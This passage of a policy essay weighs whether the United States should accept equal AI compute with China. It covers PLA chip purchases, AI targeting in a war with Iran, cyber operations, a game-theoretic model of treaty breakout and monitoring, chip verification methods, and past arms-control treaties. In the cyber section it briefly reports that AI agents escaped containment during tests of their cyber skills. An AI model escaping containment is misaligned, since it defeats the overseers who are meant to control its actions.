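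That study left out most requests for chips, but McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. In May 2025, a PLA laboratory wanted sixteen H100s to model electromagnetic and infrared characteristics using DeepSeek and Alibaba models. A request two months later was for a server with H20s to simulate a "demonstration and verification system," which might mean weapons modeling. Other PLA units wanted DeepSeek models to translate documents, analyze flight paths, coordinate groups of uncrewed vehicles and produce propaganda.

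A separate study by the business-intelligence firm WireScreen found a similar pattern. Costello (2026), in *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, analyzed more than 3,800 procurement records and identified 374 companies in the supply network. The Wire China reports that PLA units and academies made 540 requests for specific chip models from 2019 to 2025, nearly half of them for Nvidia's A100 or A800. The buyers included groups that simulate nuclear explosions, according to Thubron, in *China's military obtained Nvidia chips despite US export controls, report claims*. Many wanted only one eight-chip server. If each of the 540 requests had been for one such server and all had succeeded, the PLA would have obtained 4,320 chips. Even if every chip had been as fast as an H100, together they would have made up less than a quarter of 1 percent of the compute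 in China.

None of this proves that the PLA uses the chips at scale. A request shows that a unit wanted something, not that anyone supplied it or that it worked. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* (2026) found that at least 23 of Nvidia's listed Chinese partners had won contracts with blacklisted or military-linked buyers, but it notes that contract records do not show delivery. Public requests also leave out classified programs. Probasco and colleagues found no major weapons systems among the requests they reviewed, so the small orders may reflect which purchases China publishes more than how much compute its military has.

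Nvidia says China already has far more domestic chips than its military needs. The company wants to sell more chips there, but the small orders fit its claim fairly well. If Nvidia is right, equal national totals would give the PLA few chips it could not already get. McFaul and Bresnick see a larger effect through commercial models. The PLA adopts models that Chinese companies trained partly on American chips, so anything that slows those companies should eventually slow the PLA too. By their reasoning, an agreement giving Chinese companies equal compute would help the PLA mainly by giving it better models to adopt.

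### The war with Iran

The United States has used AI in war on a much larger scale than any of these requests describe. Stanley told the House subcommittee that two systems had helped American forces strike more than 13,000 targets in Iran within weeks. One, the Maven Smart System, grew out of Project Maven and shows intelligence and targeting on one screen. The other, the War Data Platform, supplies it with data. CNAS's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) reports that AI tools also summarized intelligence, helped rank targets and helped plan which aircraft and weapons to send.

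Stanley said that targeting that once took days now took seconds. In the same statement, he said that coordinating targets across the region had gone from weeks to hours. He did not explain what either measurement covered, and he was asking Congress to support his office's programs. But American forces averaged more than 330 strikes a day, and software may well have helped a limited number of analysts keep up.

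The number of strikes does not measure how much American forces achieved. Scharre pointed out that Iran kept firing. Faster targeting could not produce more bombs or destroy launchers that nobody had found.

Analysts cannot isolate the effect of compute in the war, because American forces also had better aircraft, satellites and weapons than Iran, and far more of them. Stanley reported four times as many users and eight times as much daily AI data use, but not how many chips the systems needed or what would have happened with half as many. Nobody has published a simulation of the campaign without the AI, the kind of test Biddle applied to a Gulf War battle. Iran also had nothing comparable to Maven, so its defeats and successes are weak evidence about a war between two countries with equal compute.

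The war did show that compute can become a target. In its early days, Iranian drones and missiles struck commercial data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Stanley took this as a sign that adversaries want to control "the means of AI production," although the data centers may also have been targeted because they are large, expensive and hard to hide. Either way, such attacks could soon end compute parity between two countries at war.

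### Cyber operations

Cyber operations are the best case for turning compute quickly into military advantage. The weapon is software, so an AI system that writes a working attack has produced a finished weapon, and copying it costs almost nothing. Anthropic gave its Mythos model the ability to find software flaws without needing a new factory or ship. In the summer of 2026, four American developers disclosed that their AI agents had escaped containment during tests of cyber skills, according to a report summary from CNAS. The escapes were accidental, but they suggest that the agents could already get past some real defenses.

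In March 2025, a PLA unit in Anhui Province asked for a cyber range, a closed network for practicing attacks, that would work with DeepSeek and offer "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration." McFaul and Bresnick caution that the documents they studied give only a limited view of China's offensive capabilities. Thubron mentions another unit that wanted A100 servers to run Hashcat, a program that recovers passwords by guessing them.

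More computing power can produce proportionally more results and still make little difference. In password guessing, for example, seven times as many chips can try seven times as many passwords in an hour. But each character in a random password can be any of 95 keyboard characters, so adding one multiplies the number of possibilities by 95. A sevenfold advantage in chips therefore lets an attacker break passwords less than half a character longer (ln 7 ÷ ln 95 ≈ 0.43), which the defender can offset by adding one character.

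Searching for flaws in software differs from guessing a password, because the defender cannot make the search 95 times harder by adding one character. If a single run of an AI agent has a probability p of finding a usable flaw, then n independent runs will find at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table compares a country that has enough compute for 100 runs against a target to a country that has seven times as much.

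| Chance that one run succeeds | Chance of success in 100 runs | Chance of success in 700 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% | 7% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 50% |
| 1% | 63% | 99.9% |
| 10% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The lead in compute matters most against the fairly hard targets in the middle of the table, because both countries succeed against easy targets and usually fail against the hardest. Real runs are not independent, since copies of one model tend to miss the same things, so extra compute would probably help less than these figures suggest. A better model raises the attacker's chance of success on each run, which is equivalent to moving down the table. If its model were ten times as likely to succeed on each run, the country with less compute would have the advantage.

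A lag of several months between Chinese and American models matters more in cyber operations than in shipbuilding. A security flaw remains usable until someone fixes it, so the country with the better model can search its rival's networks for flaws, and fix its own, before the rival has a comparable tool. Equal compute would give China a better chance of shortening the lag.

Getting into a network is still only part of an operation. The attacker has to know which machines matter, stay hidden until the right moment, and cause damage that the enemy cannot quickly repair. China has also done well in cyber operations without a lead in AI. Probasco and colleagues cite the Salt Typhoon and Volt Typhoon campaigns as signs that China can already monitor American telecommunications and might be able to disrupt critical infrastructure. China did this with about a tenth of the world's AI compute, so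 better models may add less to what skilled human hackers can do than the laboratory results suggest.

Testing how well the same force does with different amounts of compute, using the same weapons and models, would settle the matter. The Pentagon could do this fairly cheaply, at least for cyber operations. Teams could attack identical networks with a full allotment of chips, half, and a seventh, while defenders had a fixed amount, and repeat the exercise often enough to rule out luck. The Pentagon could try the same test with ships and aircraft through Ender's Foundry, the simulation project in Hegseth's strategy, though the results would depend on how realistic the simulation was. If teams with a seventh of the chips did almost as well, the United States would lose little in that kind of fighting by accepting equal national totals. If they did much worse, people who favor keeping a lead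 could use the measured effect of compute on military performance in place of the rates they now have to assume.

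## Whether an equal limit could be checked, and what cheating would gain

An experiment like that would show what the United States would lose under equal compute if China keeps to the limit. The Pentagon would also have to plan for a China that cheats, and a lead would reduce the damage from cheating. Suppose the United States has five times China's compute, and China secretly adds a fifth to its own stock. The American lead falls from 5 to 1 to about 4.2 to 1, and Washington can take months to notice without losing much. If the two countries start with equal national totals, the same hidden chips put China 20 percent ahead.

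A breakout is a secret or sudden departure from an agreed limit to gain a lead before the other side can respond. How dangerous it is depends on the response window, which is the time the other side has to act between the start of the breakout and the point where it becomes decisive.

### How long a cheater would need

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to calculate that window. He models a leading and a following country that agree to stop making their AI more capable, and asks how long the follower would need to catch up if it secretly continued. The agreement in his model limits progress rather than chips, but his equations also show what happens as the follower's compute approaches the leader's.

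The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion (ideas that reach it from the leader). In the simplest model, its speed is a + δG, where a is its speed from its own research alone, G is the gap in capability, and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. If the leader stops, the follower catches up after (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a) months.

Gan takes two of the model's inputs from the AI Futures Project: the follower is six months behind, and it would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. The 12 months is therefore an assumption, not a finding. Catching up takes longer than six months because a stopped leader produces no new ideas, so the follower has less left to copy as the gap narrows. Suppose the gap is 100 units. To fit both figures, the follower has to start by gaining about 17 units a month, 13 from the leader's ideas and a little over 3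 from its own research. At that pace it would catch up in six months, but by the time the gap is 50 units it gains only 10 a month.

Gan assumes that both countries' compute doubles every six months during the pause, and that a developer with four times the compute does research twice as fast. A secret program that starts later therefore starts with more chips. The follower needs 12 months to catch up if it cheats on the first day, 8.6 months if it cheats after a year, and 5.7 months if it cheats after two years, even though the visible gap stays the same.

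### What monitoring has to cost

To find out when both governments would keep to the agreement, Gan scores the possible outcomes in points that combine survival, control over the future and development costs. Each government gets 2.5 points if both show restraint and 1.0 in an open race. If one breaks the agreement and the other does not respond, the first gets 3.2 and the second gets 0.6.

A cheater gets 3.2 points if it succeeds, and 1.0 if the other side finds out in time and restarts its own program. If q is the chance of timely discovery, cheating brings 3.2 − 2.2q points on average, which is less than the 2.5 points from restraint once q exceeds 32 percent. If inspectors make findings at an average rate of m a month, their chance of catching a cheater within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). Deterrence therefore requires m to be at least 0.383/w. With a 12-month window, an average of one finding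 about every 31 months would be enough.

This monitoring lowers each government's payoff by 27m points. Restraint is worth only 1.5 points more than racing, so neither government will accept an m above 1.5/27, or 0.0556. At that maximum, monitoring can deter cheating only while the window is at least 0.383/0.0556, or about 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to that length after 18.9 months, and voluntary cooperation then ends. If monitoring lowers payoffs by half as much, cooperation lasts 31.8 months, and too little of the planned 36-month pause then remains for a breakout to succeed. If it lowers them by twice as much, the agreement never starts.

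Few defense planners would accept a 32 percent chance of catching a cheater, since the breakout would still succeed about two times in three. To cut the breakout's chance of success to 10 percent, inspectors would need six times as much monitoring (ln 10 ÷ 0.383 ≈ 6). At the rate Gan assumes, this would take 5.2 points from each government on the first day, more than three times what it gains from restraint.

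Gan chose these values for illustration, and he writes that no evidence guides the ones for survival and control. The dates are sensitive to them. Cooperation lasts 10.9 months instead of 18.9 if the leader needs two months to restart its program, or if compute doubles every three months. Greater danger does not necessarily prolong cooperation. In his scenario, a full-speed race has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. If governments believed that figure, the leader would at first rather wait than restart, so its threat to restart would deter nobody. Cooperation would then be possible only between month 6.1 and month 10.4. The 18.9 months are not a forecast of how long a treaty would last. A more robust result is that halving the response window doubles the monitoring that deterrence requires.

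### When the rivals are equal

If the follower has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind, it catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. At Gan's baseline cost, an agreement can start only if catching up takes at least 6.9 months, so none can start in this case. At half that cost, an agreement could start, but by his equation it would last only about five months.

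The fall from 12 months to 4.4 overstates what parity would change for China. The follower in Gan's original case depends mostly on the leader's ideas, and its own research is only as fast as 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would allow, whereas China's total compute is about a seventh of America's. Without diffusion, Gan's equation gives a follower six months behind a catch-up time of (1/γ) × ln[1 + (1 − e^(−6γ))/√s] months, where s is the follower's share of the leader's research compute and γ is the monthly growth rate of research capacity, ln 2/12. If the follower's compute never grows, the time is (1 − e^(−6γ))/(γ√s). The table applies both formulas.

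| Follower's research compute, as a share of the leader's | Months to catch up if its compute doubles every six months | Months to catch up if its compute stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.4 | 5.1 |
| 14% (a seventh) | 9.9 | 13 |
| 1% | 24 | 51 |
| 0.5% | 28 | 72 |
| 0.25% | 33 | 101 |

Raising China's compute from a seventh of America's to parity would cut the catch-up time from about ten months to 4.4, so deterrence would take a little over twice as much monitoring. Leaked ideas would shorten all of these times. Research speed scales with the square root of compute, which also helps a small cheater a great deal. A program with 0.25 percent of the leader's compute still does research at 5 percent of the leader's speed.

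The last column suggests an advantage of limiting chips instead of progress. If an agreement held both countries' compute at a fixed and equal level, the time a follower needs to catch up would stay the same each year. A follower six months behind would need about five months, which is still too short at Gan's baseline monitoring cost but long enough at half that cost. Better algorithms or a limit that rose every year could make the catch-up time change again.

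If countries have equal capability as well as equal compute, one that breaks out of the agreement has no gap to close and pulls ahead at once. Gan then has to assume how large a lead is decisive. If a decisive lead takes six months of full-speed progress, no agreement works at the baseline cost. If it takes 12 months, cooperation lasts 12.4 months, and if it takes 18, cooperation lasts 22.8.

Simply being overtaken may matter less than his main example implies. Even if the leader waits out the whole 36 months while the follower passes it, the leader moves faster after restarting and still reaches the most advanced level first, in month 39.6. The follower gains from cheating only if it can use its temporary lead, which it could do in cyber operations but hardly in shipbuilding.

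### How large a hidden project could be

Gan's follower secretly runs its whole research program, which would be difficult with inspectors in its data centers. China could expel the inspectors, but Washington would know at once and could start to respond. To keep the program secret, China would have to use chips the inspectors had never found, so it would have far less compute than the table's first row assumes.

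In one branch of Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a negotiated slowdown, a covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25 percent of the world's total of about 200 million. Only about half of that total is used for AI research, so the hidden chips amount to about 0.5 percent of the world's research compute.

Gan's equation implies that a covert program with 0.5 percent of the leader's research compute would need 28 months to close a six-month gap if its hidden chip stock keeps doubling, but six years if the stock never grows. Reaching superintelligence would take much more progress than closing that gap, so the AI Futures Project's estimate of more than a decade is plausible if the stock is fixed, but much less plausible if China can keep diverting new chips. Plan A's long response window therefore depends more on controlling new production than on finding every old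 chip.

The 500,000 figure is also fairly optimistic. The AI Futures Project estimates that if China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could have between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute when the deal started, without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. Its middle estimate is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, three times the number in the scenario, though inspectors would not yet have had a chance to find the chips.

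Current records fall far short of what any of these estimates requires. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that researchers could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave roughly a million chips, or 5 percent of the total, unaccounted for. That is twenty times the share in Plan A's scenario. The US government is not yet collecting the missing information. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, criticized new Commerce Department guidance that lets companies keep using export-controlled computing equipment they bought without a license. It is unclear how many chips Chinese companies have obtained through subsidiaries abroad, and the guidance did not require chipmakers to find out.

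Growth in the number of chips could solve much of this problem. If the world's stock rises from 20 million to 200 million chips and inspectors track every new one, the million missing today will shrink to 0.5 percent of the total, even if nobody finds them. If tracking starts only when the stock has reached 200 million, and 5 percent is again missing, that will be 10 million chips. Governments that might want an agreement in 2029 would therefore gain a lot from recording chip sales now.

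Plan A also depends on keeping algorithms from improving too quickly. A covert project with 0.25 percent of the world's compute would need algorithms 400 times more efficient to repeat a training run that had once taken all of it. At the threefold yearly improvement Dotterrer estimates, that would take about five and a half years (ln 400 ÷ ln 3). Under Plan A, developers would publish their methods, so the covert project would learn of most improvements. To limit this, the AI Futures Project wants most progress to come from added compute, and the rest from things that are hard to copy, such as very large collections of training exercises.

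How much China would gain from half a million hidden chips depends on what the agreement limits. If it only sets equal national totals, the hidden chips would let China run a fraction of a percent more AI agents, which would hardly matter in a war. If it also limits how capable AI may become, the hidden chips may be the only ones in the world used to develop AI beyond that limit. The smaller the legal stock of chips, the greater the advantage from a given number of hidden ones. Strict agreements such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft would therefore need better detection than a rule that only equalizes totals.

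### What inspectors can do now

Counting chips requires little technology. Inspectors could visit data centers, count the chips and set up cameras to check that nothing leaves. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that this could start immediately if governments granted access. Finding out what the chips are being used for is harder. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates the readiness of 20 mechanisms and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. The table covers the mechanisms most relevant to an equal limit.

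| Method | Readiness | What it could establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection on site | Usable now | How many declared chips are present | Needs access and many inspectors |
| Satellite images and power records | Usable now for large sites | Where big data centers are | Weak against small or disguised sites |
| A registry of new chips | Near-term | Where each chip goes after the factory | Needs cooperation from every chipmaker |
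| Location checks by signal timing | Near-term | Roughly where a chip is | Stronger protection against tampering needs more research |
| Metering on the chip | Needs research and development | How much computing a chip has done | No working prototype |
| Cryptographic proof of training | Needs research and development | Whether a training run was as declared | Protocols still immature |

For a location check, a trusted server sends a chip a coded question and times the answer. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick answer proves the chip is nearby. A network of several dozen servers might cost less than $1 million over several years. Metering would take much longer. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough chips had the equipment. If chipmakers had begun in 2026, metering would have been widespread between about 2031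 and 2034, but Plan A needs its inspection system in place by 2030.

Harack and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, are more hopeful. They think that with a serious effort, governments could verify rules on data center use within a few years, without waiting for a new generation of chips. Governments would build simple, single-purpose devices and install them in the data centers. Software can already recognize AI training from a data center's power and network use, with 95 percent accuracy in one set of tests. But the operators in those tests were not trying to fool the software, and nobody has systematically tested it against evasion.

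Ansari argues for the standard that international nuclear inspectors use, under which equipment need not be tamper-proof but tampering must leave evidence that inspectors can find later. A government with advanced laboratories could probably defeat the protection on a single chip, but doing so on thousands would be impractical. A flaw built into a whole production run would be more dangerous, so each country would want to examine any device the other had designed. China would be especially reluctant to accept American chips that Washington could switch off remotely.

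Undeclared sites would be the hardest to check. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellite images reliably reveal data centers that use more than 10 megawatts, roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. In one test, an image classifier identified every site above that size and missed all four below it. Smaller data centers look like ordinary commercial buildings. If a government conceals a site, outsiders cannot rule out one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the larger number would be difficult to hide. Intelligence agencies may do better than these public methods. With H100-class chips, Plan A's covert project would need about 500 megawatts, so China would probably have to spread it over many sites to hide it and work more slowly as a result.

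New chips are easier to track because TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced ones, three companies make their memory, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A would put auditors in chip factories to track new chips. The auditors would have to work in Chinese factories too, because a count based on TSMC's output would miss chips China makes itself.

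These methods suit some kinds of parity better than others. To check equal national totals, inspectors mainly have to count chips, which they can do without learning what the chips are used for. To check that each country's largest cluster is equal, they also have to know which sites work together, and that is becoming harder. Startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds, though the best models are far larger. Equal military holdings would be the hardest to verify, since armed forces can rent commercial chips and would be most reluctant to show inspectors the chips they own.

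IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. The United States could do this while keeping its lead, and the work would give a later president the option of an agreement.

### Secret data centers

Under an agreement, American intelligence agencies would search for hidden Chinese data centers and tell the president how sure they were that China was complying. They would also operate some of the American computing that China most wanted to inspect. If inspections applied equally to both countries, any intrusive enough to settle the agencies' doubts about China would also open the agencies' own facilities to Chinese inspectors. The agencies might therefore prefer to rely on spying, or advise against the agreement.

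Gan assumes that findings are true and public, which fits poorly with spying. An agency that learned of a hidden data center from an agent or an intercepted message might be unable to publish the evidence without losing the source. Beijing could deny the charge, and allies might not believe Washington. The United States could still restart its own program, but many governments would see that as the first violation.

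The political scientists Coe and Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is so rare because a state needs to see much of what a rival has to be sure the rival is complying, and that information can also help the state attack or defeat the rival. An agreement works only if inspections can reveal enough to detect cheating without making either country insecure. For some weapons this is impossible, and the countries keep arming even though both would be better off with a limit.

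An inspection of a data center could reveal its location, its power supply and the times when it was busiest. Iran's strikes on data centers in the Gulf showed that an enemy could use such locations to choose targets. Access to the computing itself could reveal far more, including which communications an agency can read and which targets a military is studying. Gan notes that his monitoring cost covers only resources, not the danger of exposing these secrets. In his example, monitoring costs 27 points per unit, and an agreement cannot start if it costs more than 47. Governments would therefore refuse an agreement if they valued the secrets they would lose at even three-quarters of the direct cost of inspection.

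Negotiators could exempt classified data centers, count their chips, or put a cap on them. An exemption would protect secrets best and would probably be easiest for the agencies to accept, but it could make the limit meaningless. One 100-megawatt center of the kind the Pentagon plans would hold about 90,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.45 percent of today's world total. One exempt center of that size would give China almost twice the share of world compute that Plan A's scenario gives to an entire covert project, and China would not have to hide the building.

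Inspectors could include the chips in classified centers in each national total by counting every shipment before it went in and checking later that nothing had come out. They would not need to see the machines at work. This would show whether the two countries' totals were equal, but it would also reveal where the centers were. Inspectors could avoid revealing the locations by subtracting the chips in open data centers from all the chips ever made, but they could not tell which part of the remainder was classified chips, hidden chips or errors.

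A cap would make it less important to tell them apart. Each country could have an equal classified allowance, and any remainder above it would count as a violation. The allowance would have to be larger than the likely error in the count. This could not work today, because the unaccounted million is about 11 times the size of the Pentagon's planned center, but it could work once factories recorded where every chip went. The catch-up times could help set the allowance. A secret program with 1 percent of the leader's research compute would need about two years to make up a six-month gap, while one with 10 percent would need about 11 months.

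A small cap with no inspection of the work done under it seems the most practical of the three options for an agreement on equal national totals. One percent of present American compute would be about 144,000 H100-equivalents, enough for one of the Pentagon's 100-megawatt centers and more than half of another. The same cap would be riskier under an agreement that also limited how capable AI could become, since either country could use its allowance to train a forbidden model. An American agency that wanted a larger allowance would have to accept an equally large Chinese one that it could not inspect.

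## What the Pentagon asked for when it accepted parity before

The United States has agreed before not to outbuild a rival in weapons its armed forces considered central. It did so with battleships in 1922, long-range nuclear missiles in 1972, and tanks, artillery and combat aircraft in 1990. These agreements are the best available evidence of what American officers might demand in exchange for accepting equal compute, although only the 1922 agreement limited anything much like compute.

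### Battleships, 1922

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building large battleships. The US Navy's General Board, a panel of senior officers advising on fleet plans, wanted a navy equal to Britain's and twice the size of Japan's. According to *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones*, the board proposed that all three countries keep building until the American and British fleets each had 1,000,000 tons of capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers) and Japan's had 600,000. Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes preferred to "stop now." Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties* (1922) describes his plan to destroy over half of the capital-ship tonnage that the three navies had built or were building.

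The *Treaty Between the Five Powers Concerning the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1922), known as the Washington Naval Treaty, allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons each and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. The General Board had asked for twice Japan's strength, but its ceilings had the same ratio as the treaty, so its disagreement with Hughes was largely about the size of the fleet. By Lanchester's square law, a five-to-three advantage gives about 2.8 times the fighting strength at any fleet size, provided the ships are equally good and all reach the battle.

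Japan's strategists also disliked the ratio, and its chief delegate demanded a freeze on Pacific fortifications, as the U.S. Naval Institute recounts. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains that Japan accepted the lower figure in return for a promise by the United States and Britain not to turn their Pacific islands into naval bases. The US Navy would therefore have had to fight far from its repair yards, and many of its ships might not have reached a battle near Japan. If two-fifths of its battleships had stayed behind or broken down on the way, the rest would have met Japan's fleet in equal numbers. Naval officers complained that the treaty had weakened them, but Congress probably would not have paid for the larger fleet or the bases. For years it did not even fund the fleet the treaty allowed.

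The negotiators also bargained over quality. Japan insisted on keeping the *Mutsu*, a new battleship on Hughes's list for scrapping. In *Smaller Navies*, a newspaper report from December 1921, Hughes explained that the change in tonnage was small but made a "considerable difference as to efficiency." The United States was therefore allowed to finish two modern ships and scrap two old ones. Britain could build two new ships because it had only one designed after the battle of Jutland in 1916. According to the naval history site Naval Gazing (2018), this removed Britain's disadvantage in quality. Later replacements could not exceed 35,000 tons. The United States accepted equality with Britain in numbers and quality but kept a numerical lead over Japan, the country its navy most expected to fight.

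### Missile launchers, 1972

When the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks began in 1969, the United States and the Soviet Union had about the same number of land-based intercontinental missiles, and the United States was ahead in submarine missiles. Van Cleave (1972), a former adviser to the US delegation, testified in *Military Implications of the Treaty on the Limitations of Antiballistic Missile Systems* that the American position weakened during the talks. Washington first wanted a freeze that would preserve a small American lead, then reportedly proposed equal ceilings, and finally accepted fewer launchers than the Soviet Union.

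The two governments signed the SALT I agreements in May 1972. A treaty restricted missile defenses, and a five-year Interim Agreement froze the number of offensive launchers.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missile launchers | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine missile launchers, maximum | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines, maximum | 44 | 62 |
| Nuclear weapons on missiles and bombers, mid-1974 | 7,940 | 2,600 |

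Under the protocol that NTI reproduces, a country had to retire older launchers before it could reach its submarine maximum. The totals were therefore about 1,710 American launchers and 2,358 Soviet ones, a Soviet advantage of 38 percent. But the agreement did not count warheads or bombers, and the United States had more than three times as many bombers as the Soviet Union.

The United States could tolerate the launcher numbers because the agreement did not count warheads. It had begun to deploy multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles, or MIRVs, which let one missile carry several warheads and send each to a different target. Article IV of the agreement, which the National Academies reprint, expressly allowed both countries to modernize and replace their missiles. According to Department of Defense figures, the United States added no launchers or bombers between mid-1973 and mid-1974,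 but its deliverable weapons rose from 6,784 to 7,940. The Soviet Union added 135 launchers but only 400 weapons in the same period.

### The Chiefs' assurances

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, had wanted equal totals, with each country free to choose its own mix of missiles. According to Poole (2013), in the Chiefs' official history, *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy, 1969–1972*, they consented late and under pressure. In March 1972, Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, told the secretary of defense that if Admiral Thomas Moorer, the chairman, could not line up the others, "maybe we shouldn't reappoint him." On May 1, Moorer gave Nixon three reasons to accept the Soviet offer: American bombers, American technology and "our very superior hand in MIRVs." He made the Chiefs' support conditional on faster work on Trident, a new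 missile submarine.

The evening before the signing, Nixon's staff in Washington called to say he was distressed that the Chiefs objected to leaving some older Soviet submarines out of the count. Moorer held two conference calls with the service chiefs. They first offered to "acquiesce," then settled on "in accord" when the White House asked for more supportive wording. Their approval is therefore rather weak evidence that they thought the balance was safe.

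Their conditions are better evidence of what they wanted. On June 2 they asked Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird for three "assurances," in the form of a national program with an annual review:

- a broad range of intelligence operations to check Soviet compliance;
- aggressive improvement and modernization of American forces;
- vigorous research and development.

They also wanted missile defenses around Washington, enough nuclear material for new warheads, faster work on cruise missiles, and no comprehensive ban on nuclear tests. They warned that the American advantage could disappear if the Soviet Union concentrated on MIRVs. So they would accept a limit on launchers if the government promised to keep competing in everything else.

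Van Cleave thought these conditions exposed the agreement's weakness, because if the country needed a large modernization program to be safe under the limits, the limits had not solved its strategic problem. He expected the Soviet Union to do much more within the rules than the United States, and he objected that Congress would be formally approving Soviet superiority. He would not have ratified the agreements himself, but he was sure that the Senate would, so he advised it to vote "Yes, but…" and to put the "but" into the defense budget.

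Congress largely funded the new weapons, but it never paid for the defenses around Washington. Funding for Trident rose from $794 million in the 1973 budget to $1,435 million in 1974, and the Pentagon requested $2,043 million for 1975. The first Trident submarine became operational in 1981 and the first B-1 bomber in 1986, well after the five-year agreement was due to expire.

### The Jackson amendment and essential equivalence

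Senator Henry Jackson of Washington State, a Democrat who favored large defense budgets, was determined that no later treaty should give the Soviet Union higher numbers. The Senate adopted his amendment by 56 votes to 35 and then approved the Interim Agreement by 88 to 2. The amendment became part of Public Law 92-448, the *Congressional Joint Resolution on the Interim Agreement* (1973). In it, Congress asked the president to seek a treaty that would not limit the United States to lower levels of intercontinental forces than the Soviet Union. The request did not bind the president, but a treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, so Jackson's views mattered. According to a Department of Defense history, Nixon let him choose the general who would represent the Chiefs at the next round of talks.

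James Schlesinger became secretary of defense in 1973. In *Strategic Forces*, Schlesinger (1974) called for "essential equivalence" between American and Soviet strategic forces, and said that the Soviet Union and "third audiences" had to perceive it too. Neither country could have a large advantage that the other could not balance, but the forces did not have to match missile for missile. In *FY77 Defense Budget Perspectives*, Rumsfeld (1976) still described American policy as "rough equivalence."

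Schlesinger had reason to worry, because the American lead in warheads was temporary. Soviet engineers tested MIRVs in 1973, when American officials had thought the Soviets were five years from developing them, according to Time's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente*. Soviet missiles were also larger, and Schlesinger calculated that new models could raise the land-based force's payload from 6 or 7 million pounds to between 10 and 12 million, enough for about 7,000 warheads of one to two megatons each. Once both countries could divide a payload among several warheads, the Soviet advantage in launchers and payload would matter much more. SALT II, signed in 1979, limited each country to 2,400 missile launchers and bombers and 1,320 missiles with MIRVs, but Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* records that the United States did not ratify it after the Soviet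 invasion of Afghanistan.

### Tanks, artillery and aircraft, 1990

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe set equal limits on NATO and Warsaw Pact weapons between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. Each alliance could have 20,000 tanks, 30,000 other armored combat vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters. A separate rule limited any one country to about a third of the two alliances' combined limit, which for tanks meant 13,300.

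The treaty limited the number of weapons but not their quality. A new American M1A1 and a Soviet T-55 designed in the 1950s each counted as one tank, and either side could replace old models with better ones. It also did not limit training, sensors, munitions or command networks. American negotiators kept warships out of the treaty, as the US Navy wanted. The Soviet Union exploited the treaty's geographical limit by moving tens of thousands of weapons east of the Urals before signing.

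The Joint Chiefs supported ratification, and the Senate approved the treaty by 90 votes to 4 in November 1991. The chiefs had little to regret, because the second offset was meant to overcome the Soviet advantage in numbers, and Moscow had now agreed to destroy far more equipment than NATO would. By the time the Senate voted, the war in Kuwait had also shown how well American equipment and crews performed against an army with Soviet weapons.

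### How well the pattern holds

These cases suggest that Washington accepts equal numbers when it keeps a lead in quality. The table shows what each limit covered and what it left unrestricted. It also includes a possible agreement that would hold both countries to the same total compute.

| Limited quantity | US position in that quantity beforehand | Main things left free | US position in those |
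|---|---|---|---|
| Capital-ship tonnage, 1922 | Strong, with a large building program | Smaller warships, gunnery, training | No clear lead over Britain |
| Missile launchers, 1972 | Behind, with the gap growing | Warheads per missile, accuracy, bombers | Well ahead |
| Conventional weapons in Europe, 1990 | Behind | Quality of each weapon, training, warships | Well ahead |
| National compute | About seven to one ahead | Algorithms, data, military use | Ahead in some, by an uncertain margin |

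The 1990 treaty fits the pattern well. So does SALT I, in which the United States accepted even less than numerical parity. The naval treaty hardly fits. Hughes accepted equality with Britain without a qualitative lead, probably because few Americans expected to fight Britain, and he did not offer equality to Japan.

Another explanation for these decisions is that Washington gave up things it was not going to build anyway. Congress would probably not have paid for the General Board's fleet. In March 1972, Nixon said of land-based missiles, "We can't build and they know it." Kissinger told skeptical members of Congress that the aim was to slow the Soviet buildup until the next generation of American weapons was ready. By 1990, Washington was already planning to cut its forces in Europe.

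Three cases are too few to decide between the explanations, especially since both fit 1972 and 1990. But under either explanation, equal national compute would be harder to accept. American companies are paying for the data centers with their own money, so a president who agreed to a limit would be giving up chips the country would otherwise have gotten.

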